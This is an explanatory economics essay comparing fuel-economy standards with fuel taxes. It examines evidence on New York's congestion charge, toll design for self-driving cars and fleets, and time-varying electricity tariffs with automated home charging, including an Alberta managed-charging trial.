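Chargers are easier to meter than cars because they already measure the power they deliver. A camera can record that a car entered the city centre, but a toll per kilometre requires a record of the car's route, which owners may not want to share. A higher toll for empty cars would also require knowing whether anyone was inside.

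A regulator can test one copy of a program and learn how every unmodified copy will behave. A rule that new chargers wait until midnight by default is therefore easy to check at the factory. Checking whether owners have since changed the setting is much harder, and a regulator that cannot do so will know little about how the chargers behave now. It may also end up regulating whatever is easy to check, even if that is only loosely connected to the harm.

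### Fuel-economy standards against fuel taxes

American fuel-economy rules have this weakness. Since Congress created them in 1975, the Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards have set a minimum for the average miles per gallon of the new vehicles each company sells. The standards are meant to reduce fuel use. A fuel tax would also do this, and economists have compared the two for decades.

Fuel economy standards apply to a car's rating in a laboratory test, so two cars with the same rating count equally, even if one is driven heavily for decades and the other is never driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards. Its *PRIA Appendix 2* (2025), an analysis in support of weaker standards, calls the link between the standards and total fuel use "indirect and incidental".

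A fuel tax gives people a reason to drive less, buy a more efficient car and scrap an inefficient one sooner. A standard affects only which new cars people buy, so it misses the fuel that could be saved in the other two ways, even where saving it would be cheap. The equivalent in the neighbours' case would be making the nurse shift all 10 kWh, at a cost of $20 instead of $4.

Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, compared a fuel economy standard with a gasoline tax using a model of car companies and households, based mainly on American data from 1997 to 2001. Raising the standard by one mile per gallon cut gasoline use by 3% in the long run, but it cost three to six times as much as a comparable tax. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler complied by selling fewer large, powerful vehicles, but other companies sold more of them, which offset some of the savings. Some of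 these other companies had room to spare under the standard. The rest chose to violate it and pay a fixed fine, then $50 per vehicle for each mile per gallon they fell short, so the rule worked like a price for them.

*Should a vehicle fuel economy standard be combined with an economy-wide greenhouse…* (Karplus, Paltsev and colleagues, 2013) found an even wider gap. In its economy-wide simulation, a standard was at least six to fourteen times less cost-effective than a fuel tax that saved the same amount of gasoline. The only comparable earlier estimate that Jacobsen knew of implies a ratio of about three. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the tax is more cost-effective in all of these estimates. Anderson and Sallee's (2016) literature review, *Designing Policies to Make Cars Greener*, also concluded that standards are substantially less efficient than a fuel tax.

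Karplus and colleagues also tested adding a fuel-economy standard to a cap on economy-wide greenhouse gas emissions. The cap already fixes the total, so the standard only changes where the cuts happen. It forced expensive cuts in cars' emissions in place of cheaper cuts elsewhere, which made the cap costlier to meet. A grid company that caps the load on a transformer and also dictates each charger's hours risks the same waste.

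Standards also save less fuel than expected from the cars' ratings. A more efficient car is cheaper to run, so people drive it more, and research that Jacobsen cites found that this can offset 5% to 10% of the savings. The effect on used cars offsets more. The standard raises the price of inefficient new cars, so old ones hold their value and stay on the road longer. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that owners scrap about 7% fewer cars when used-car values rise by 10%, and that 13% to 16% of the expected fuel savings are lost as a result.

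A household that drives 12,000 miles a year and replaces a 25-mile-per-gallon car with a 30-mile-per-gallon one would save 80 gallons a year if nothing else changed. But extra driving uses 4 to 8 of those gallons, and older cars that other people keep longer burn another 10 to 13, so the net saving is about 59 to 66 gallons.

A limit on fuel per mile does not limit the miles driven, and this matters more if cars can drive themselves. The Sacramento households with chauffeurs drove 60% more. If this household also drove 60% more in its new car, it would burn 640 gallons a year, compared with 480 in the old one.

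The effect on the total number of cars is less clear. Jacobsen and van Benthem later cautioned that they had not estimated it, because that would also require knowing how many people give up driving when cars become more expensive. *Estimating the Costs and Benefits of Fuel-Economy Standards*, which modelled new and used cars together, found that weakening the American standards would enlarge the fleet over time and bring smaller benefits than simpler models show.

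Used cars also change who pays. Richer households buy most of the new cars, so they bear most of the cost at first. Years later the effects reach the used-car market, where they hurt poorer households most. That market accounts for nearly half of the gross cost in Jacobsen's model. Over the long run, the standard took a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. A fuel tax can also be hard on poorer drivers, but it raises revenue that a government can return to them.

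### Why some people still prefer standards

Defenders of standards argue that car buyers give too little weight to future fuel savings. Suppose a more efficient engine adds $1,500 to the price of a car and saves $2,000 in fuel over its life. A buyer who counts only two thirds of the savings values them at $1,333, turns the engine down and ends up $500 worse off. A fuel tax could change the buyer's mind, but because the buyer would undercount the tax too, it would have to raise fuel costs by 12.5% just to correct the mistake, before any charge for pollution. Every mile driven would then cost too much, a problem that requiring the efficient engine avoids.

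The evidence that buyers make this mistake is mixed. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, in *How Attractive Are Fuel Economy Standards*, cites some recent research finding that buyers value fuel savings almost fully, and other research finding that they count only about two thirds of what regulators usually assume. Even if buyers do undercount, a standard may not leave them better off. *How Much Do Consumers Value Fuel Economy and Performance?* found that American buyers undervalue fuel savings but care a lot about performance, which carmakers have held back since 2012 to meet tighter standards. The lost performance was worth about as much to buyers as the fuel they saved. The standard's remaining benefit is to everyone else, and a tax could also provide that.

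Whether buyers undervalue fuel can determine the result of a cost-benefit analysis. NHTSA put the annual benefits of its proposal to weaken the standards at $18 billion to $20 billion, of which $17 billion to $18 billion came from letting buyers have the kinds of cars they prefer. NHTSA assumed that free choice cannot leave buyers worse off, which rules out the mistake that standards are supposed to correct. Jacobsen's model also infers what is good for households from what they choose, so it overstates the cost of a standard if buyers do undervalue fuel.

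The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar objection when it set out to repeal its own greenhouse gas standards for cars. Resources for the Future's *Repealing Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards Would Hurt Households Rather than Help Them* criticises the agency for assuming, without support, that carmakers' responses to tighter standards harm buyers enough to cancel about 79% of the fuel savings. The research group modelled those responses directly and concluded that repeal would hurt households. Its companion analysis, *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, also calls it arbitrary to count only the first two and a half years of fuel savings.

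Buyers' mistakes are a weaker argument for rules when software makes the decision. A charger can take full account of a tariff every night. Its owner still chooses which charger to buy and how to set it up, and may overlook the running costs. The argument is therefore stronger for a standard for new devices than for a rule about when a well-programmed charger starts.

The other defence of standards is that they are easier to pass than a tax. The World Economic Forum's *The unintended consequences of ambitious fuel-economy standards* (2015) reports a University of Chicago survey in which 92% of economists preferred a gasoline tax to tighter fuel-economy standards, compared with 22% of the American public. Drivers see a tax every time they fill up, whereas the cost of a standard is hidden in the price of a car. In *The case of the missing gas tax*, from MIT News, Karplus described the tighter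 standards as a political victory that made little economic sense. But if no legislature will pass the tax, the realistic alternative to a standard may be no policy, so the standard could still be worth having even though a tax would be cheaper.

The American fuel economy standards were easier to pass, but that has not made them last. On 25 September 2026 the head of NHTSA signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which weakens them. Under the old rules, the projected average for model year 2031 was 50.4 miles per gallon. The agency now expects 34.9, according to CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026).

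## Setting a congestion charge

Unlike the fuel-economy standards, New York's congestion charge took decades to introduce but has so far survived political opposition. Mayors had proposed versions of it since the 1970s, and it took effect on 5 January 2025. President Trump said it would kill the city, and his administration tried to revoke its approval until a federal judge ruled the attempt unlawful. In November 2026 the same administration offered other large cities $100 million for traffic schemes that can include tolls like New York's, as Nessen reports in *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (2026).

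### New York's toll

Drivers pay $9 to take a private car into Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays, or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends, and a quarter of that overnight. The charge applies to each car once a day, however often it enters. Taxi passengers instead pay 75 cents a trip, and ride-hailing passengers pay $1.50. Two highways along the rivers are free. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway and buses, receives the money. Its board had approved a $15 toll, but the governor paused the scheme and revived it at $9, so politics influenced the price more than any estimate of the marginal external cost did. The toll will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

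Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, measured the effect in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* using Google Maps data on driving speeds. Traffic in most American cities is lighter in January and February than in the months before, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, so they used other cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the toll. In the first version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), those cities were Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore. Speeds in the zone rose 18%, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles per hour, and they estimated that the toll alone raised them by 15%.

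The latest version, from August 2026, puts the rise at 11%. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% afterwards, probably because some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. The gain persisted because every returning driver still has to pay, whereas the gains from widening a road often disappear.

Traffic just outside the zone improved after the launch, although most economists in one survey had been unsure whether it would get worse. Speeds rose 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers were heading to or from the zone, and 1% to 1.5% even on main roads with little such traffic. Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster, trips out of it 6.2% faster, and trips that never touched it 0.4% to 1.9% faster. The study's first version had estimated much larger gains on the approach roads, so the early numbers deserve caution.

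*Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) reached a different conclusion about spillovers, finding signs that drivers had diverted to untolled bridges. It also estimated that traffic in the zone fell by 40%, though it acknowledged that the true figure may be closer to 20%. The official figure for the first year is an 11% drop in vehicles entering. Because the study compares streets within Manhattan, any traffic that moved from tolled to untolled streets would count twice. The Google data are better suited to the question because they cover the whole region.

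A modest fall in traffic could speed up so many roads in New York because delay there rises steeply with traffic, while in Bangalore it rises in a straight line. The steepness varies from road to road. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar amounts of traffic, but speeds rose by over 5 miles per hour more on the bridge because it had been operating at a steeper part of its delay curve. A regulator choosing where to put a toll would want to find roads where delay is similarly sensitive to traffic.

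### Who gained

The charge leaves most people who drive into the zone worse off. Slides for an earlier draft, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, report 274,000 private car trips a day, with drivers paying an average of $7.90 and saving less than three minutes per trip. At $40 an hour, the time saved is worth about $1.90, so the driver loses about $6. Cook and colleagues later calculated that such a driver gains only if they value their time at more than $153 an hour.

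The gains went to drivers who did not pay the charge. Their average trip became only about eight seconds faster, according to Gizmodo's *Turns Out Congestion Pricing Has Been Good for Drivers in the Suburbs*, but there are over a hundred times as many of these trips, and together they save 461,000 hours a week. With time valued at $40 an hour, Cook and colleagues estimate that drivers as a group gained at least $14.3 million a week, before counting toll revenue or any environmental benefit. They would break even with time valued at $21 an hour or less. These dollar figures come from an intermediate draft, but the latest version still finds that unpriced trips account for most of the effect on drivers.

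That estimate depends on adding up time savings too small to notice. Someone who doubts that saving 450 people eight seconds each is as good as saving one person an hour will think the benefit is much smaller.

### Evidence that points the other way

New York's speed indicator, based on yellow taxi data, shows no improvement. NYC DOT, the city's transportation department, reports an average of 7.8 miles per hour in the business district in fiscal year 2023 and 6.9 in both 2024 and 2025. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) reports that the indicator has since fallen to 6.5, the lowest in the city's open records. Audacy's *NYC taxis and buses pick up speed with congestion pricing toll* cites another count of taxi trips, from the nonprofit Regional Plan Association, that shows a slight rise in speed.

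| Source | Comparison | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Zone with the toll against an estimate of the zone without it | +11% |
| State figures, in SparkyData | Zone in 2025 against the year before | +4% |
| Regional Plan Association, in Audacy | Taxi trips starting or ending in the zone, January to October 2025 against 2024 | +1.4% |
| City's taxi indicator, in SparkyData | Latest reading against fiscal 2025 | about −6% |

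Only the top row is an estimate of the toll's effect compared with no toll. Taxi speeds had been falling since 2021, so the toll could be working even if speeds rose only slightly or fell slightly. But the top and bottom rows are hard to reconcile. If the toll makes taxis 11% faster and they now average 6.5 miles per hour, without it they would have slowed from 6.9 a year earlier to about 5.9. The two measures cover different vehicles and hours, which may explain some of the gap. The 11% is the best estimate available, but it will remain uncertain until someone explains the rest.

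Traffic entering the zone has not rebounded. SparkyData found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below the same period in 2025. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7%, while those by taxis and ride-hailing cars rose 2%.

Ambulances may have benefited too. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.6 million records to compare incidents just inside and just outside the 60th Street boundary, before and after the toll. Total travel time near the boundary fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5% to 6%. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Shows Yet Another Benefit to Congestion Pricing* (2026) notes that only seven to nine seconds of this came off the drive to the patient and the rest came off the drive to hospital, and that the effect was inconsistent deeper in the zone.

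That split matters because in March 2025 the fire department, which runs the ambulances, began requiring crews to use the nearest hospital. Comparing the two sides of the boundary removes the rule's effect only if the rule shortened journeys equally on both. The department disputes the finding, saying that ambulances took 57 seconds longer to reach life-threatening emergencies in the zone in 2025 than in 2024. It blames staffing and the number of calls. But response times rose in every part of the city, so the toll could still have limited the rise in the zone.

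New York's congestion toll has had little effect on air quality. The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026) used a full year of measurements and found no significant change, either in the zone or in neighbourhoods where residents had feared extra trucks. Vehicles produce only about 14% of the city's fine-particle emissions, so cutting traffic by a tenth would lower the total by roughly 1.4%, too little to detect. Warren (2026), in *Congestion pricing hasn't changed much about NYC's air quality, city report finds*, contrasts this result with a Cornell study that found much cleaner air in lower Manhattan and a Columbia study that found dirtier air in the South Bronx. A weakness of the city's analysis is that it relies on a single expressway to estimate what would have happened without the toll, but Cook and colleagues used other cities for comparison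 and also found little effect on air quality.

### Fairness and the money

The usual objection to a congestion charge is that rich drivers pay it without noticing, while poor drivers must pay an amount that hurts or stay away. People who cannot change their hours or route are least able to avoid it. *Road Pricing under Heterogeneity* (Ater, Ross and colleagues, 2026), a study of nearly 10,000 Israeli drivers, found that the economic case for a charge depends on who can change their plans and how the revenue is used (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *Travel choices and toll revenue shape the gains from congestion pricing*).

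One reply is to refund the revenue. In the two-road town, the right toll cost drivers as much as it saved them, so an equal refund would leave every driver 15 minutes better off. The refund must not depend on how much a person drives, or it would cancel the toll. When people differ, an equal refund does not leave everyone better off. In the simulated Bangalore scheme, peak-hour travellers still lost.

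New York spends the money on public transport instead. The MTA expects the toll to support about $15 billion of repairs and improvements to trains and buses. This helps the many people who never drive into Manhattan, but someone who still has to drive there gets little of the money back.

The other reply, made in *Equity and Road Pricing* (Manville, 2026), is that a price can be fair even if some people can't afford it. Most people think it fair that households pay for water. Some households can't afford it, and the usual remedy is to help them with the bill, because making water free for everyone would mostly help people with large gardens. By the same reasoning, a driver who delays a full bus ought to pay for that delay, and a poor driver who can't pay needs money more than free roads. The argument is sound, but it does little for that driver if the city introduces the charge and never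 provides the help.

The form of the help also matters. Low-income residents of New York can get half off the toll after their first ten trips in a month. Someone who makes twenty trips pays $135 instead of $180, but each trip after the tenth costs $4.50 and still delays other people as much as a full-price trip. A payment of $45 a month would help that driver equally and leave the toll at $9, and the driver could take the train and keep the money. But it would cost the city more, because people who make fewer trips, or none, would also qualify. *Credit-Based vs. Discount-Based Congestion Pricing* (2026) compared discounts with travel credits on highways with tolled express lanes and found that either can do better, depending on the road network, the drivers and the regulator's goals.

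Public support for a congestion charge often rises after people have experienced it. In Stockholm, 36% of residents supported the charge before it began and 66% did a year later. New York's charge had 29% support the month before it began.

### Charging a car with nobody in it

Economists would ideally price every road by the minute. In Hierons's model of New York, this would be worth $21.7 million a week, and a zone covering only lower Manhattan would capture over a third of that. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls* explains that cities use zones instead because tracking every trip with roadside sensors is expensive and people object to satellite tracking on privacy grounds.

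A daily charge for entering a zone works tolerably for human drivers because nearly all of them drive in, park and drive out. A self-driving car can keep driving instead of parking, and the charge then bears almost no relation to the congestion the car causes.

Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In*, by a supporter of the toll, estimates that each minute of driving in the zone delays other vehicles by a total of two minutes. If time is worth $30 an hour, that delay is worth a dollar per minute of driving, or about $8.57 a mile at seven miles an hour. The table applies the per-minute rate to three cars whose owners work in the zone, 15 minutes' drive from its edge.

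| What the car does | Minutes driven in the zone | Cost to others | New York's toll | Charge at $8.57 a mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives in, parks, drives out | 30 | $30 | $9 | $30 |
| Drops its owner, goes home empty, returns for the evening trip | 60 | $60 | $9 | $60 |
| Drops its owner and circles for eight hours at two miles an hour | 510 | $510 | $9 | $167 |

The dollar figure is rough, and the right charge would be lower, since the delay each car causes shrinks as traffic thins. The pattern matters more than the exact figure. Once an owner has paid the $9, another trip or another hour in the zone is free. A charge per mile also applies to the trip home, but a car that is only waiting can reduce its bill by crawling, which badly delays the traffic behind it. A charge per minute of driving removes the incentive to crawl. Adam Millard-Ball described this problem in *The Autonomous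 Vehicle Parking Problem* (2019). In that simulation of San Francisco, circling cost an owner only about 50 cents an hour, and 2,000 circling cars could slow downtown traffic to less than two miles an hour.

The cost of metering should fall because a self-driving car already tracks its location. Privacy remains a problem, though the car could calculate the charge on board and send the regulator only the total.

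An empty car takes up as much road as a full one, so both should pay the same if the charge equals the full external cost. Nearly every real charge is lower than that. A surcharge on empty cars then makes sense, because many empty trips are made only to avoid a parking fee, and owners would lose little by giving them up. The surcharge would also fall on much more valuable empty trips, such as one to collect a person who can't drive.

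New York, by contrast, charges taxis for each passenger trip, so an empty taxi pays nothing extra to cruise. If the city extended those rules to robotaxis, it would not charge for their empty miles, which make up nearly half of Waymo's total in California. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that the scheme already charges taxis, ride-hailing and deliveries too little, since private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone. Taxi entries have risen since then, which fits their argument.

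No city has yet measured how privately owned self-driving cars respond to a toll, so predictions rest on simulations and on how human drivers behave. Self-driving cars would plausibly go further out of their way to avoid a toll. Suppose a ten-minute detour avoids a $4 toll. For a driver whose time is worth $30 an hour, the detour costs $5, so paying the toll is cheaper. If a passenger values time 31% less, as in the survey experiment mentioned earlier, the detour costs only $3.45 and the car takes it. An empty car takes it whenever the extra electricity and wear cost less than $4. Self-driving cars might therefore fill the streets around a toll zone with diverted traffic, which did not happen with New York's toll.

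### Fixed or changing rates

New York charges the same $9 from early morning until nine at night. The flat rate is less wasteful than it might seem, because Manhattan traffic is slow at nearly every hour, with average speeds below 15 miles per hour even at three in the morning. A flat rate would leave most of the problem unaddressed in Bangalore, where a trip at nine in the morning delays others eleven times as much as one at seven.

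Some American highways have toll lanes whose price changes with the traffic. Software could follow such a price much more closely than a person can, which is an advantage as long as the cars don't all respond the same way at once. In the two-road town, where the cars were identical, changing the toll each morning in response to the previous day's traffic would not have stopped the daily swings, because any price that attracted one car would have attracted them all.

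If only a tenth of the cars reconsidered their route each day, the split would settle within about five percentage points of even, and the average trip would take at most 45.2 minutes, compared with an ideal of 45. A regulator can get a similar effect without changing the cars' software by quoting the toll to one car at a time and raising it slightly with each booking. Early cars book the short road, and bookings stop once the toll makes the roads equally attractive. A toll timetable published months ahead is simpler and gives people time to plan, but it can't respond to a crash or a snowstorm.

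### One toll or two

A self-driving car that follows the car in front more closely than a human driver would takes up less road. If it takes up half the space, it causes about half the delay, so its charge should be $3 where a human-driven car's is $6. If its software leaves longer gaps than a human driver would, its charge should be higher than the human-driven car's.

Self-driving and human-driven cars sometimes also need different tolls to get each kind onto the right road. Daniel Lazar, Samuel Coogan and Ramtin Pedarsani proved in *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) that if both kinds pay the same toll on each road, total delay can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. Their model has parallel roads, delay that rises linearly with traffic, and self-driving cars that save more space on some roads than on others.

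In one example, a motorway and an old street connect two towns, and 100 human-driven cars and 1,000 self-driving cars make the trip. On the motorway, the self-driving cars form tight convoys and cause practically no delay, but each human-driven car breaks up the convoys and delays everyone there by 36 seconds. On the street, each car of either kind delays everyone there by 3.6 seconds.

Total delay is lowest when the 1,000 self-driving cars take the motorway, where they lose no time, and the 100 human drivers take the street, where each loses six minutes. The total is then ten hours. If the two groups swap roads, the human-driven cars slow the motorway by an hour and the self-driving cars slow the street by an hour. The total rises to 1,100 hours, 110 times as much, but nobody gains by switching roads because both are equally slow.

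A common toll can't reliably fix this, because it changes how attractive each road is by the same amount for both kinds of car. If the motorway toll is equivalent to six minutes, the best arrangement becomes stable, but so do others almost as bad as the swap. Whatever the common toll, the cars can get stuck in a pattern with at least 850 hours of delay. With more extreme numbers, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

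Charging human-driven and self-driving cars different tolls solves the problem. Suppose human-driven cars must pay a toll equivalent to 70 minutes of delay to use the motorway, and self-driving cars pay nothing. The delay on the street is only 66 minutes even with all 1,100 cars on it, so every human driver takes the street. The self-driving cars take the motorway, which is otherwise empty. Nobody pays the toll, and the only stable pattern is the best one. Lazar and colleagues showed how to design tolls with this property for any network of the kind they studied.

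The proof doesn't extend to a whole city's streets, and it assumes that the regulator knows how much space each kind of car takes on each road. The toll also raises a fairness problem. People who drive themselves will often have older cars and less money, and in the example the toll keeps them off the fast road for the benefit of people who bought newer cars. The total saving is easily large enough to compensate them, but someone would have to arrange the payments.

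### When a company runs the fleet

A company with many cars on a road delays itself. Suppose one more car would cause $6 of delay to the others, and a quarter of those others belong to the same company. Then $1.50 of the cost falls on its own fleet, and the company will take that into account without a toll. Only the remaining $4.50 falls on other people. If the company's share of the traffic is s, its efficient toll is therefore

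(1 − s) × the marginal external cost

A company with half the traffic should pay $3 because it already bears half of the $6 in delay that each extra car causes. Charging it the full $6 would make it act as if an extra car caused $9 of delay, and it would run too few cars. A company with all the traffic should pay nothing. In the two-road town, it would send half its cars down each road without a charge, because that gives its fleet the shortest average trip. Jan Brueckner worked out the same rule for airlines at crowded airports in 2002.

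The discount does not apply to individually owned cars, even if they all run the same software. On a road with a thousand cars, each owner bears about a thousandth of the delay their car causes, so the discount would be less than a cent. The manufacturer could in principle program the cars to reduce total delay for all its customers, but the program would then sometimes send one customer the slow way to save time for others. A program that serves its owner won't do that, so the cars would not limit the delay they cause each other, which is the reason for the discount.

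The formula fails for fleets when the company doesn't take into account the delay to its own cars. If each robotaxi takes the quickest route for its own passenger, the company is acting like many separate owners and should pay the full toll. Passengers also bear much of the delay, so the company is hurt by it only if slower trips cost it money or customers. A company that charges by the minute may even earn more in a traffic jam.

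Other drivers can also undo the company's restraint. If it takes a car off a busy road and a private car immediately fills the gap, its fleet moves no faster, so it has no reason to hold back. In a 1995 study of Minneapolis–St Paul airport, Joseph Daniel found that the timing of flights was more consistent with a dominant airline that ignored the delays it caused its own flights than with one that took them into account. A company with little competition may already set fares so high that it runs too few cars, in which case even the discounted toll is too high.

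The company's share of traffic must also be specific to each road and hour. A fleet that makes up 5% of a city's traffic might make up 40% on a few downtown streets at midnight and almost none on the ring road at eight in the morning, so a single citywide discount would be wrong nearly everywhere.

Tesla plans to let owners place their cars in its managed fleet, so the toll on a car could depend on who is using it. A discount could be justified while Tesla dispatches the car, if the company actually routes its cars to avoid delaying one another, but the full toll applies when the owner takes it to work.

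## Setting electricity prices that change with time

Utilities can charge by the hour more easily than cities can charge for roads, because every home already has an electricity meter and many newer meters record hourly use. Most American households still pay one price around the clock. In 2023, 45% of American households lived where the utility offered a price that varies over the day, and 14% of customers in those places paid one, according to official figures cited in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024). That is about one household in sixteen.

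Electricity costs far more to supply at seven on a winter evening, when the grid needs its most expensive power stations, than at three on a windy night. Under a flat price, a charger's owner pays the same at both times, so a charger that serves its owner can't save them money by waiting.

### Three tariffs and what devices do with them

A time-of-use tariff follows a fixed timetable. In Ontario, where more than 90% of households pay this way, the summer weekday price in 2019 was highest from 11 a.m. to 5 p.m. A critical-peak tariff charges an ordinary price for nearly the whole year and a very high one for a few hours on days when the supplier expects a shortage. Customers usually get a day's notice. Some suppliers instead pay customers to use less during those hours. A real-time tariff changes with the wholesale price, every hour or more often.

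| | Time-of-use | Critical-peak | Real-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charger | Starts when the cheap period starts | Avoids the announced hours | Picks the cheapest hours before the owner leaves |
| Home battery | Fills up in the cheap period and runs the house in the expensive one | Fills up beforehand and runs the house through the event | Buys and sells whenever the price gap covers its losses |
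| Thermostat | Cools the house before the expensive period, then lets it warm up | Does the same on the announced days | Moves cooling toward cheaper hours |

A battery loses roughly a tenth of the electricity that passes through it. Power bought at 10 cents therefore effectively costs about 11 cents, and storing it saves money only if the later price exceeds that plus the cost of battery wear. A thermostat can cool a house in advance, but only by a few hours, because the cool air leaks out. Car charging is the most flexible, because the car is parked all night and only has to be full by morning. A charger also draws the most power, adding 5 to 12 kilowatts to a home that otherwise typically draws between 0.5 and 5 kilowatts over the course of a day.

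### What automation adds

People respond weakly to electricity prices when they have to act on them themselves. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) followed about 1,000 Canadian households for 17 months. Each household in the three programmes had its own random schedule of three or four three-hour "peak events" a month, and earned $1 to $3 for cutting its use by 10% to 50%. One group had to turn things down by hand. A second could switch off its heaters, water tank or car charger from a phone. The third had the same equipment, but the utility switched it off automatically unless the household cancelled by pressing a button.

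The automatic group cut its use by 26.3% during events, the phone group by 4.8% and the manual group by 5.3%. Neither the phone controls nor doubling the top reward made a difference. A few households in the phone group did very well, but they opened the app on 61% of days to earn a few dollars. Fewer of the invited households joined the automatic programme than the manual one (42% against 59%). Averaged over everyone invited, automation still saved more, at about 11% against 3% for the manual programme.

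The utility operated the devices in that experiment, so the results show how much it helps when people don't have to act, but not how an owner's own agent would respond to a price. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Ontario that comes closer to testing this. The thermostat manufacturer Ecobee encouraged 1,319 randomly chosen households to turn on a feature that responds to the time-of-use tariff, and left 814 others alone. The feature cools the house early and then lets the temperature rise by up to four degrees, depending on how aggressive a setting the owner chooses.

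The feature cut the air conditioner's running time in peak hours by 44 minutes, or 88%. Indoor temperatures were only about a quarter of a degree further from the owner's preference than before, and the two thirds of households who were usually out during the day noticed no extra discomfort. Few people overrode it. The saving was 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, which helps explain why hardly anyone would do this by hand. These households had volunteered to share their data and already owned smart thermostats, so other people might be less patient with the feature.

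Two older trials support the same conclusion. In *Welfare Effects of Home Automation Technology with Dynamic Pricing*, Bollinger and Hartmann found that automation cut demand more than twice as much as a device that only gave information. In *Empowering Consumers Through Data and Smart Technology*, households with smart thermostats cut their peak use by up to 48%, but moved much of that use to off-peak hours.

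Drivers of electric cars respond to changing prices even without automation if enough money is at stake. Bernard, Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Dynamic Prices on Electric Vehicle Public Charging Demand*, ran an experiment with about 110,000 British customers of a public-charging app. When wholesale electricity was cheap, the app offered discounts at about a fifth of the chargers in its network. *Public EV Charging Price Plunge Trial* (Bernard, 2025), the trial's registered plan, proposed around 15 such events, with each customer assigned at different times to several of four groups: no message, a message about green electricity, a 15% discount and a 40% discount.

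The 40% discount raised charging on the platform by 117%, and the 15% discount raised it by 30%. The green message had no effect, according to a summary by Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation agency. About half of the increase came from people who switched from other charging apps, which doesn't help the grid because those cars would have charged anyway. With the larger discount, the rest is still a rise of more than 50%. A driver who buys 30 kilowatt-hours at 60 pence each saves £7.20 with that discount, far more than the Canadian households could earn in an evening. However, the plan assumed that only about 1.6 in every thousand customers would charge during an event, so even twice as many would be a small load.

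The response may also last only as long as the payments. In *Show Me the Money!*, an earlier Canadian experiment on charging times, owners responded strongly to payments but went back to their old hours when the payments stopped.

### Ten cars at ten o'clock

Automation makes a tariff work better, but it also makes many homes do the same thing at the same moment. Suppose ten electric cars share a street's transformer, and each needs 21 kilowatt-hours a night, or three hours at 7 kilowatts. Under a flat price, each car starts charging when its owner gets home and plugs it in, and two owners get home every hour from five to nine. At most six cars charge at once, so the charging load peaks at 42 kilowatts.

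Now the grid company makes electricity cheaper from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. All ten chargers wait until ten o'clock and then start at once. The load jumps to 70 kilowatts, stays there until 1 a.m. and then drops to zero for the last five cheap hours. The tariff helps the power stations by moving 80% of the charging out of the hours before 10 p.m. But the transformer in the earlier example had only 50 kilowatts to spare in the evening. Even if that rises to 60 as people go to bed, the street now has a new overload, called a shadow peak.

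Engineers have had a formula for the effect since 1964, when Boiteux and Stasi published a rule for sizing a transformer. For homes numbered i, the capacity it needs is

Σ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ)

Here q̄ᵢ is a home's average demand at the peak, σᵢ measures how much that demand varies, and λ is a safety margin. Kᵢ measures how closely changes in the home's demand match changes in the whole street's demand. For ten similar homes with unrelated habits, K is 1/√10, or about 0.32. If all ten follow the same timetable, K is 1, and the street needs roughly three times as much margin. Adding a charger raises σ, and charging on a shared timetable also raises K.

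Across a whole country, millions of households with different habits even each other out, but a transformer often serves fewer than a dozen homes.

### The Alberta experiment

Bailey and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 202 electric cars in Alberta, mostly around Edmonton and Calgary. The grid company FortisAlberta sponsored the trial, and an app called Optiwatt recorded every charge. After observing the cars for three months, the economists randomly divided them into three groups. The 62 cars in the control group stayed on a flat price. Owners of the 70 cars in the time-of-use group earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., a discount of about 19%. Owners of the 70 cars in the managed-charging group earned 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour on all their home charging but let Optiwatt choose the hours. They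 set a departure time and a charge level, and could press a button to charge immediately if they gave up that day's reward.

Few streets in Alberta have ten electric cars, so the economists simulated shared transformers. They divided the cars in each group into sets of ten, treated each set as if it shared a transformer, and gave it a random capacity limit each day. After allowing for the electricity ten ordinary homes would use, they had room under the limit for one to three cars to charge at once. Owners in the time-of-use and control groups did not know about the simulated transformers. In the managed group, Optiwatt made the cars take turns charging to stay under the limit, and allowed an overload only when it could not otherwise charge every car in time.

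| Change compared with the control group | Time-of-use | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Charging in peak hours | −48% | −11% (could be chance) |
| Charging in off-peak hours | +54% | +13% (could be chance) |
| Overload in peak hours | −70% | −66% |
| Overload in off-peak hours | +133% | −20% (could be chance) |
| Highest demand on the transformer | +24% | −17% |

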